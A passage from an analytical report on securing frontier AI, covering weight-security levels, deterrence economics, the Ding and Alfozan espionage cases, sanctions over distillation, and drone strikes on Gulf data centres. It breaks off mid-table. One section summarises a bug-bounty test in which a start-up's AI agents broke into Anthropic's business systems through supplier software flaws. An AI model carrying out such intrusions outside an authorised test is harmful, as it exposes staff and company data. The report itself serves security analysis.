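Some losses also stay secret. IAPS reports that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. A company that keeps a breach quiet avoids some damage to its reputation, and other companies don't learn from the breach.

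Competition makes strong security harder to justify. Suppose it costs each of two rivals $1 billion a year and saves each $1.5 billion in thefts. If only one adopts it, that company also loses $2 billion in sales to its faster competitor.

| | Rival adopts strong security | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts it | Gains $0.5 billion | Loses $1.5 billion |
| Company does not | Gains $2 billion | No change |

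Each company earns more by not adopting Security Level 5, whatever its rival does, so neither adopts it, although both would be better off if both did. The figures are invented, but Nevo describes the same problem among American AI companies.

### The case against paying for perfection

Brundage agrees that companies can't afford this alone, but he doesn't conclude that they should all be at SL5. He thinks some measures would destroy what they are supposed to protect. For example, if every employee needed a security clearance, American companies would lose foreign researchers they can't replace.

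Brundage also points to cases where strong security works at a bearable cost. Nobody has stolen and used a nuclear weapon, even though the weapons have to be ready at short notice. A few private keys underpin secure connections across the internet and would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. In both cases people get the benefit without handling the asset. Brundage wants the same for model weights, with several people approving any transfer and protection that a company can tighten for its most sensitive models. He wants governments to pay for some of the research so that each company doesn't have to solve the problem separately.

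His target, that theft should cost much more than training, works against a thief who could train a comparable model. A state that lacks the chips may pay far more than the training cost, because it can get such a model only by stealing it. The target also leaves out the harm a stolen model could do. If a model cost $200 million to train and could help someone do $10 billion of damage, the public would want it protected well beyond the point where stealing it costs more than training one.

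Brundage's argument is still a good reason to limit SL5 to a few models, but a weaker reason to stop at SL3 or SL4 for those models.

### What companies promised

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 or moving towards SL3. She thought a few had started on parts of SL4 and that others were much further behind. This was her own judgement, since the companies don't publish their levels.

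AI companies' published security commitments in 2025 were modest. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which doesn't cover criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that would substantially help someone cause mass deaths. OpenAI promised no specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these policies often, so the details may have changed.

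Anthropic promised more concrete steps that spring. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* lists employee clearance levels, insider-risk training and searches for surveillance equipment. The searches look more sensible since the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder. But these measures are for SL3 and SL4 at most, and they don't put the weights on a separate network. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though that doesn't commit either company to following it.

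### Cathedral's twelve hours

In October 2026 the public learned that Cathedral, a security start-up, had broken into Anthropic's systems while testing them under a programme that pays for reports of flaws. Its staff had tried for several days and failed. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

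Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and seen some customers' and partners' contact details. It said Cathedral had not reached source code or weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post article, reports that Anthropic thought Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

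Both companies had something to gain from their version. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, and Anthropic was preparing to go public. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

The test shows very little about how well the weights were protected. If Cathedral's agents deliberately took as little as possible, they would probably have left the weights alone whether or not they could reach them. Suppose someone thinks the weights were equally likely to be well or badly protected, and that the agents would have reached badly protected weights one time in ten. Learning that the agents didn't reach the weights should raise that person's confidence in the protection only from 50% to about 53%.

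The intrusion is more useful as evidence about the steps before a theft. Salaries, job offers and private messages would help a spy choose whom to bribe or impersonate. Some of the Slack messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models, and a single message can contain a research idea. Anthropic caught an intruder who intended to report the intrusion to the company, while RAND notes that most advanced state-backed groups stay hidden for years.

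Under the SL5 draft, an intruder in the sales software would have no network path to the weights. But the draft also protects research that would help a rival build a similar model, so staff would have to discuss that research on the closed network instead of in ordinary chat software. Everyday burdens like this make SL5 unpopular.

### How other industries enforce security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies. Regulators or industry groups set them up because they believed the market alone wouldn't produce enough security. A regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks and penalties. Companies complied less where any of these was weak.

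Nuclear power has one of the strictest sets of security rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each American plant, inspects it and stages mock attacks on it, but its rules don't require an operator to withstand an attack by a foreign enemy. Health care rules cover everyone from large hospital groups to single doctors, so they let each provider choose some measures to suit its size. Congress let the law behind the chemical security rules expire in 2023, and federal inspections under it stopped.

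The leading AI companies are few and the possible harm is large, so nuclear power seems the closer comparison. It also suggests that the state would have to take on part of the job at SL5, because even nuclear operators don't face the strongest states alone. Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
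| Law with inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
| Condition for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certificate from an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

A law that binds every leading American company would also solve the problem of the two rivals, since neither would lose sales to the other, but it wouldn't bind foreign competitors. An industry certificate would be quicker to set up, but a company that expected to fail could stay out.

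Inspectors would also need a suitable standard. FAI found that the common ones weren't written for AI training. For example, they rely on inspecting traffic at the edge of a company's network, but most traffic in a training cluster flows between machines inside the network. FAI recommends adapting an existing government standard, as Thiergart and colleagues did to write theirs. In its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), the American standards agency NIST also looks for gaps between the threats and existing protection.

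### Prepare now, switch on later

Nevo and Thiergart both argue for developing SL5 now without necessarily using it. The tools would then be ready if a model ever needed them, and research could continue at full speed in the meantime.

An invented example shows when this pays. Over a five-year period, a company has a 50% chance of needing to protect a model from the strongest states during the last two years. Running SL5 costs $3 billion a year, mostly in slower research, and preparing for it costs $1 billion. The expected harm is $6 billion for each year that such a model is unprotected. The company can switch SL5 on in six months if it has prepared, but otherwise can't do so within the two years.

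| Policy | Cost if no such model appears | Cost if one does | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run SL5 from the start | $16 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Prepare, then switch on if needed | $1 billion | $8.5 billion | $4.75 billion |
| Do nothing | $0 | $12 billion | $6 billion |

Preparing is the cheapest policy if the chance of such a model is above about 22%. But if the company bears only a quarter of the harm, doing nothing costs it an average of $1.5 billion, while preparing costs it at least $2.5 billion. Even a prepared company wouldn't switch SL5 on, because it would spend $3 billion a year to avoid $1.5 billion of its own losses. A government that pays for the preparation would therefore also need a way to make companies switch SL5 on.

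The six months also matter because a company may discover how dangerous a model is only after training it, and a thief who copies the weights before the switch will still have them afterward. Nevo proposes building small pilot facilities early, which could house such a model in an emergency and be used to test the technology and train staff.

The Task Force wants American companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from IST, which hosts the group, warns that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research, the situation Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 for.

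## Prosecution, public accusation and trade penalties

Even a company at Security Level 5 would have staff who could betray it, and most companies are far below that level. Punishment may put off some of the thieves whom security doesn't stop. The economist Gary Becker worked out when it should in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats a crime as a gamble. The offender gains G from a theft and runs a risk p of suffering a penalty F. The penalty is the money value that the offender puts on everything they would lose, including freedom and a career. Someone who weighs the two coolly will leave the theft alone if:

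G < p × F

Suppose an engineer could sell a company's secrets for $2 million and would regard prison and the end of a career as a $5 million loss. The theft pays if the chance of punishment is below 40%, because the expected penalty is then less than $2 million. Raising the chance from 30% to 50%, for example, raises the expected penalty from $1.5 million to $2.5 million, which is enough to make the theft unprofitable.

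### Catching more thieves or punishing them harder

In Becker's formula, a higher chance of punishment and a heavier penalty work equally well. A 30% chance of a $7 million penalty would also stop the engineer. Heavy, rare punishment then looks cheaper for the state, since raising a fine costs almost nothing and catching more thieves takes more investigators.

Real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of getting caught than to extra years on an already long sentence. Daniel Nagin's research review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much firmer evidence for the first effect than for the second. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) studied Buenos Aires, where police began guarding Jewish buildings after a 1994 bombing. Car theft fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, with no effect one or two blocks away.

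Severe penalties can also deter crime. Under a 1994 California law, a third serious offence could bring 25 years to life in prison. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) found that the law cut arrests by 17% to 20% among people who already had two such convictions, a modest effect for so severe a penalty.

One likely reason is that the extra years come at the end of the sentence. Suppose someone minds each further year in prison 80% as much as the year before. Doubling a five-year sentence then makes it feel only a third worse, while doubling the chance of a five-year sentence doubles the expected penalty. Engineers may plan more carefully than car thieves, so severity might deter them more, but there have been too few AI theft cases to tell.

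### One big theft or ten small ones

If each theft has a 10% chance of being detected, a thief who steals ten times has a 65% chance of being caught at least once. Repeated attempts therefore help the defender here, although they helped the attacker who needed only one success.

Suppose the engineer sells the $2 million of secrets in ten batches, and detection always leads to the $5 million penalty. Each batch brings in $200,000 but adds $500,000 of expected penalty, so even the first isn't worth stealing. If the same secrets fit into one file, the engineer gains $2 million for the same $500,000 expected penalty. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to deter that theft, which is more than most people could lose.

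This is why punishment works better against stolen computing and distillation than against the theft of weights. A thief of weights may need only one copy, so the owner has to raise the chance of identifying the thief from that single theft, for example with a watermark that survives in the stolen file.

### The trial of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied confidential files to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The charges didn't concern model weights. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files and roughly 14,000 pages, with 105 documents at the core of the case, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found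 guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies*.

Ding was founding a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, while he still worked for Google. An intern swiped his badge at Google's office when he was in China. In November 2023 he pitched the company in Beijing at an event run by the investment firm MiraclePlus, according to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that Google locked him out of its network after learning of a public pitch like this one.

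Ding was caught because he advertised, about 18 months after he began copying the files. A spy who quietly passed the same files to a government would have had no reason to appear on a stage, so Ding's case probably overstates the chance of catching a more careful thief.

His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. The law requires an owner to take reasonable steps to protect a secret, and they said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of these files. The jury rejected the argument, but limiting access to files can still help convict a thief as well as prevent theft.

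In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which required proof that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. He found the evidence insufficient, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, months after most of the copying. Chhabria called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

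| | Prison term |
|---|---|
| Maximum for each theft count | 10 years |
| What prosecutors asked for | Nearly 6 years |
| Standard range for the offence | 0 to 6 months |
| What Ding's lawyers asked for | None (3 months of home confinement) |
| Sentence on 1 September 2026 | One day short of 12 months |

*Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reports the prosecutors' request, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard range. Chhabria went above that range partly for deterrence. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

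Other thieves have received harsher sentences. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to stealing missile-detection technology, got 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced*. Ding's penalty could still change, because the government is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

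His lawyers argued that he had already suffered enough to deter others, because his company is defunct, he may have to leave the United States, and no technology company will trust him again. They had a point, since a career in this industry is worth a great deal. But he was sentenced more than four years after he copied the first file, and a penalty that comes so late probably deters less.

### The recorder at OpenAI

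Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026, has pleaded not guilty and has not been tried. According to the Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the company found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a conference-room television on 30 September, put a camera in the room, and filmed him checking behind the television.

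The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before his family's one-way flight to Riyadh. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, so a week's delay could have left almost no chance of punishing him. When an employee can flee to such a country, the chance of punishment depends on how fast the company notices the theft and calls the police.

OpenAI's speed may be a little less impressive than it looks. Prosecutors say that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. If so, most of the recording went unnoticed until a routine check found the device. Prosecutors also say that he was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government.

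Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse motive. They say he has no covert ties to the Saudi state and gave investigators access to his phone, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). The indictment charges him only with intercepting conversations, not with theft or espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) pointed out. In early November, Judge Chhabria, who also has this case, doubted that Alfozan should stay in jail unless the government produced evidence of a more serious crime.

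Alfozan earned $385,000 a year and received $2.2 million in equity when he joined, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. An engineer in his position who lost five years of that salary and all of the equity would lose about $4.1 million. That is most of the $5 million penalty in the first example, without counting any time in prison. So dismissal may deter a well-paid engineer more than a sentence like Ding's does.

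Prosecution deters an engineer much less if they have a good job waiting abroad, which a foreign government that wants AI staff can offer. A government can also pay an offender's costs. On learning at Alfozan's first bail hearing that the Saudi consulate had offered to post his whole bond, the judge asked, "Is he risking anything?" (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). His lawyers said he would pledge his own savings, about $1 million, but the judge kept him in jail. Whatever the truth about Alfozan, a thief with a state's backing faces a smaller penalty, F, than the same thief alone, and a company can't do much about that except raise p, the chance of being caught.

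### Penalties for companies abroad

American courts cannot jail employees of a Chinese company who stay in China. Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* (2026) points out that lawsuits also often fall short when the thief or the beneficiary is overseas. The American government can still penalise such companies by freezing their American assets, cutting them off from American banks, or putting them on the Entity List. American firms need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to anyone on that list, and the government will probably refuse it.

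The September 2026 advisory accused six Chinese companies of distillation but carried no penalty. The table lists it with the other American measures of the year.

| Date (2026) | Measure | Target | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | First sanctions under a law against trade secret theft | A Russian, his company and an affiliate | Stolen secrets of an American company |
| 8 June | Addition to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and others | Military links |
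| 8 September | Public accusation | Six AI companies, including Alibaba | Distillation |
| 19 October | Sanctions under the same law as in February | Ding's company, MiraclePlus and three affiliates | Google's stolen secrets |
| 16 November | Licences for remote use of American chips | Chinese companies generally | Getting round export controls |

Only the public accusation is about distillation. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for firms whose distillation crossed into theft, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). By mid-October the government had not put any firm on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Some members of Congress wanted to sanction distillers, but Tom's Hardware reported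 in September that no official action had followed. In January the House had passed a bill on a related matter, remote access to American computing.

Trade penalties are quicker than a trial and reach people abroad, but they carry a higher risk of punishing the wrong firm. In the October sanctions, the State Department said MiraclePlus had given Ding's company seed money for a stake in it. MiraclePlus denied investing and said nobody had contacted it beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). A jury would have heard both sides before any penalty, but the State Department could act without one. It did so two months after a judge had found that the evidence didn't tie Ding's theft to the Chinese government, a tie the sanctions law doesn't require.

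Mistaken attribution also weakens deterrence. A company that expects the same penalty whether or not it steals has no reason to refrain. Accurate attribution is therefore worth paying for even when the accused company will deny the accusation. Attribution is particularly hard in distillation, where one set of fraudulent accounts may send requests for several companies.

### Whether distillation counts as theft

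The sanctions law applies to people who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, "significant theft of trade secrets" of Americans, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The files Ding took fit that description, but a model's answers fit it poorly because the provider sells them to the public.

American trade secret law lets people study a product to learn how it works, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. So training on openly bought answers is probably no more than a breach of contract, while using false names to extract hidden reasoning is much closer to theft. The case for sanctions is therefore strongest against campaigns to extract hidden reasoning, and a provider that hides its reasoning strengthens its legal position as well as its defences.

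The September advisory calls distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research" (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials also defended it as a standard method, but told the US Commerce Department they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitment, according to an American official who described the meeting to Reuters.

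The Entity List avoids the problem because the government needs to find only that a company threatens national security or foreign policy. This makes a listing easier to justify legally, but it also lets China argue, with some reason, that the United States is using security powers in a commercial dispute. A listing for distillation would look more credible if the government published enough of its evidence for other countries to check.

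### When the punisher pays too

Becker's formula leaves out the cost of punishing, which is small when a court fines a thief but can be large when one state penalises another's companies, because the other state may retaliate. Two weeks after the Pentagon's June list, China imposed export and procurement restrictions on 56 American entities. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) considered the restrictions a likely response to the list. China also threatened countermeasures over the distillation charges in September, and "necessary measures" after the October sanctions and again over the November chip rule.

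An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the government held off to avoid raising tensions, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). The caution is understandable because China controls rare earth minerals that American chip and defence firms need. Critics told Reuters that trade policy was overshadowing a critical security tool and that the delay had probably let American technology reach adversaries. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at an American think tank, compared the list to "whack-a-mole" because listed companies reappear in other forms and the government has to keep adding names.

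An invented example shows how the prospect of retaliation weakens the threat of putting a company on the Entity List. A Chinese company gains $50 million from a distillation campaign, and being listed would cost it $400 million, so the threat deters it if it thinks the chance of listing is above 12.5%. Listing the company after the campaign would prevent $200 million of further copying from American providers, but China's retaliation would cost American companies $300 million. Washington would therefore do better not to list it. The company can predict this, so it puts the chance of listing near zero and is not deterred.

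The calculation changes if Washington expects to face the same choice many times. If listing one company also deterred five others, it would prevent $1.2 billion of copying, enough to justify the $300 million cost. A government that lets the first few cases go therefore also loses a chance to deter later ones. But the example assumes the listing would deter the others, and China could raise its retaliation each time.

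A public accusation takes far fewer resources than prosecution or trade penalties and is less provocative. It can warn customers and other providers, and it gives allies a reason to inspect their own data centres. However, it reveals some of what the accuser can detect. If no penalty ever follows, each new accusation also gives companies more reason to think that one is unlikely.

### Whether the companies changed course

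Public naming alone has a poor record so far. Anthropic named DeepSeek and Moonshot in February, and both were collecting Claude's answers again by summer. Losing their anonymity hurt Storm-2139's members, but DeepSeek and Moonshot sell products under their own names and have powerful defenders at home.

Chinese developers have since shown some signs of caution. They have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of answers for training begins, one person told Reuters. They may mean to respect the limits or to work just inside them. But Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry. Government policy encourages its use in factories, though the documents do not tell companies to distil American models.

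Better defences seem to have done more than threats. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This account comes from one anonymous source and covers one model, and a company that misses a release date has reasons to blame others. Still, the account is consistent with OpenAI's tests, in which extracting hidden reasoning became much harder.

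The November chip rule may delay Z.AI and Moonshot further. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, American suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies computing power equivalent to more than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

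The rule may slow Chinese AI, but it has a serious flaw as a punishment for distillation, because it also applies to companies that never distilled anything. Suppose that losing overseas computing would cost a company $400 million, and that the company expects a 50% chance of this if it does not distil and 60% if it does. Distilling then adds only $40 million to its expected loss, less than the $50 million it gains from the campaign. The rule may also raise that gain, since a company short of chips benefits more from answers that another company's chips have already produced. If the gain rose to $80 million, distilling would have to raise the chance of losing overseas computing by more than 20 percentage points for the threat to deter it.

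Access to the same computing could also be a reward. If Washington offered licences to companies that stopped distilling and let outsiders check, a company with a 50% chance of losing access could cut that risk to, say, 10% by accepting. A company that broke the deal would then risk $160 million to gain $80 million. Washington would need a way to verify that a company had stopped, and it would have to accept stronger Chinese rivals, which its chip controls are meant to prevent.

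## Drone attacks on Gulf data centres: rebuild, harden or move

Trade penalties do little against an attacker who is already at war with the country imposing them. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Iran wanted to destroy the sites, not steal from them, and the sites ran general cloud services, such as banking apps, rather than frontier models. The case is still useful because owners and customers had to decide whether to move while the attacks continued, and many of the prices are public.

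### Two regions knocked out

The war began in February with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. Drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE, and another damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power and water damage from putting out the fires (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

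Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026) reported that by 25 March drones had disrupted Amazon's Bahrain cloud region for the second time in a month. In April more damage took the whole region offline. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported that Amazon then told customers to move whatever they could still reach and restore the rest from backups elsewhere, and warned that repairs would take several months.

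In September more than 130 Amazon cloud services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored just five at each, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. On 15 September Amazon gave up on recovering some customer data. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reported that customers had lost everything they kept only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three parts of the UAE region. Most had already restored their systems elsewhere. Amazon is replacing equipment in the UAE and says it will give an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

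Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power. A region's zones lie within about 100 km of each other, and a customer who uses several can keep running when one fails. Using several zones works well against fires and power cuts, which usually affect one zone at a time. If each of three zones had an independent 5% chance of failing each year, the chance of losing two or more in the same year would be about 0.7%. But an enemy can aim at several zones at once, and the UAE region lost two of its three zones together, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

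Amazon gave customers about $150 million in credits, according to a Forbes estimate in Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*. Insurance didn't cover the damage because standard policies exclude war. The credits were about a third of one per cent of AWS's quarterly revenue, so Amazon could afford them. The estimate leaves out the cost of rebuilding and most of the customers' losses.

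The threat of drone attacks remains. In mid-November Iran said it had fired six drones at an American radar in Bahrain, its second claimed attack there in a week after a lull, according to The National's *Iran attacks Bahrain in 'blatant challenge' to peace push* (2026).

### Paying to stay

Insurance premiums are the closest thing to a market price for the risk. *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that $100 million of cover against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million in April. At the April price, an insurer breaks even if one such policy in twenty pays out in full each year. Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover* reported even higher Gulf rates of 6% to 8% of a property's value, compared with well under 1% in peacetime.

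Insurance pays for damage but doesn't prevent it, so it is a way of tolerating losses. The most cover a developer could buy for one data centre fell from $3 billion to about $100 million. That is one three-hundredth of the cost of Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of an AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi.

Hardening a data centre can mean anything from fencing it to housing it in a cave. Moneywise puts the cost of fencing, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at $5 million to $20 million a site, but these mostly stop intruders and car bombs. Against drones, the business newsletter EnterpriseAM lists jamming equipment and nets as cheaper options and systems that shoot drones down as costlier ones. It gives no prices, and nobody seems to have published what it would cost to give a data centre its own air defence.

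Air defence also has to work nearly every time. If it stops 95% of drones, an attack by six drones has about a 26% chance of getting at least one through, and an attack by 20 has a 64% chance. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war. The expense is easier to justify when one system covers many targets, and the analyst Jesse Marks has argued that Gulf governments should bring data centres under the defences that already protect their oil refineries.

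Building underground has the clearest price. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports Larry Hall's estimate of more than $2,000 a square foot in the United States, twice the cost of building above ground. Hall has a commercial interest, since his company sells bunkers. He thinks building in the Gulf could cost more, depending on the terrain. A shelter for an average data centre might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Construction takes more than three years, compared with one and a half to three above ground, and underground sites are harder to maintain and expand.

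Doubling the cost of the building matters less for AI than for ordinary cloud services, because most of the money goes on chips. Hindustan Times puts a gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion or more. Moneywise puts basic construction, without equipment, at about $12 million a megawatt, or $12 billion a gigawatt. If building underground doubled the construction cost, the total would rise by about a quarter. Delay could add nearly as much, since a gigawatt site that earned $10 billion a year would lose that sum by opening a year late.

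The UAE is also considering spreading out its AI campus. The original plan put 5 gigawatts on one site of 26 square kilometres, or about $250 billion of equipment at $50 billion a gigawatt. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, officials now favour a network of sites across the country, with air defences, blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling, and some buildings underground. Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. Reuters couldn't determine how this would affect the cost or timetable.

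Spreading data centres out limits how much one attack can destroy and lets the remaining sites take over some of the work. But it doesn't reduce the number of drones Iran can send, and every site in the UAE is within their range. Ten sites also need ten sets of air defences, or have to share a few. AWS had already spread its zones out, but not far enough to make a difference in a war.

### Moving the work and leaving the building

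A data centre can't be moved out of a war zone, but its customers can move their data and software, and some did so quickly. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, moved overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

Many government agencies, banks and hospitals could not switch to working sites abroad during the failure because they must keep their data inside the country, according to TeleGeography. The UAE has since let some organisations move data abroad. Changing such a rule costs a government very little compared with burying a data centre, and it would have helped more before the attacks. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were already exploring "digital embassies", in which data held abroad stays under the home country's law, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026).

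Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist, told Jones that the cheapest protection for data is to keep copies in different regions. If a second copy costs a company $100,000 a year and losing its data would cost $5 million, the copy is worth having when the chance of losing the original is above 2% a year. The companies that permanently lost data in Bahrain were those that had kept it only there and hadn't moved it in time.

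### Who stayed and who waited

Most owners stayed in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM reported in October that work on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects had generally continued. Microsoft is building a 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi and plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, although only $2 billion of that is new. Amazon and Microsoft kept their plans to open data centres in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia is farther from the drones that hit Amazon, but the Houthis, an Iranian ally in Yemen, have sharply increased their attacks on it.

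Stargate UAE is also going ahead, with some changes to protect it from air attack, even though Iran published a video in April naming it as a possible target. Khazna, the company building the campus, told Khaleej Times (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026) that it had bought hundreds of pieces of equipment and moved them to the site before the fighting disrupted supplies. That helps explain the decision to continue, because the owner can't recover money already spent on a half-built site by stopping, and so has to weigh only the cost of finishing it against the income it will bring.

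Companies that hadn't yet spent the money were more careful. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to be the campus's first tenant and eventually to take 20% of its capacity, but in September 2026 it still hadn't signed a lease, people familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times. OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress" in the UAE. The developer Pure Data Centre Group paused its Middle East investment, Tech Newsday reported. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become warier of investing more there. Leaving a lease unsigned costs little while a company waits to see what happens, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to delay.

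Some demand went to Europe instead. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported growing investor interest there, but also that the conflict had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres by mid-March. The four Amazon sites known by April to be damaged would be under 2% of that total. The risk differs greatly between owners, since Iran chose its targets partly by company and has published a list of 18 more companies. Khazna says all its existing data centres kept running.

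### When moving pays

An owner who expects to be attacked every year can compare a yearly loss with a one-off moving cost by converting the yearly loss into a single sum. At a discount rate of 10%, $10 today is worth as much as $1 a year for ever, because $10 invested at 10% pays $1 a year. So a yearly loss is worth ten times its size now. The owner should move if:

M + (E + R) ÷ r < S ÷ r

Here M is the cost of moving, E the extra yearly running cost in the new place, R the yearly losses from attacks that continue there, S the yearly losses from staying, and r the discount rate. Moving pays when its yearly saving, S − R − E, exceeds the yearly interest on the cost of moving, rM.

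Suppose a data centre suffers two attacks a year that cost $50 million each. Staying costs $100 million a year, or $1 billion in present value. Moving costs $300 million upfront, adds $40 million a year to running costs and cuts attacks to 0.2 a year. The present value of those costs is $300 million + $400 million + $100 million = $800 million, so the owner should move. With one attack a year, or 0.1 after moving, staying costs $500 million and moving costs $750 million, so the owner should stay. The two options cost the same at about 1.6 attacks a year.

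An owner who stays can also harden the data centre. Suppose nets, jammers and stronger walls cost $120 million in present value and prevent 30% of the losses.

| Attacks a year if the owner stays | Stay as before | Stay and harden | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
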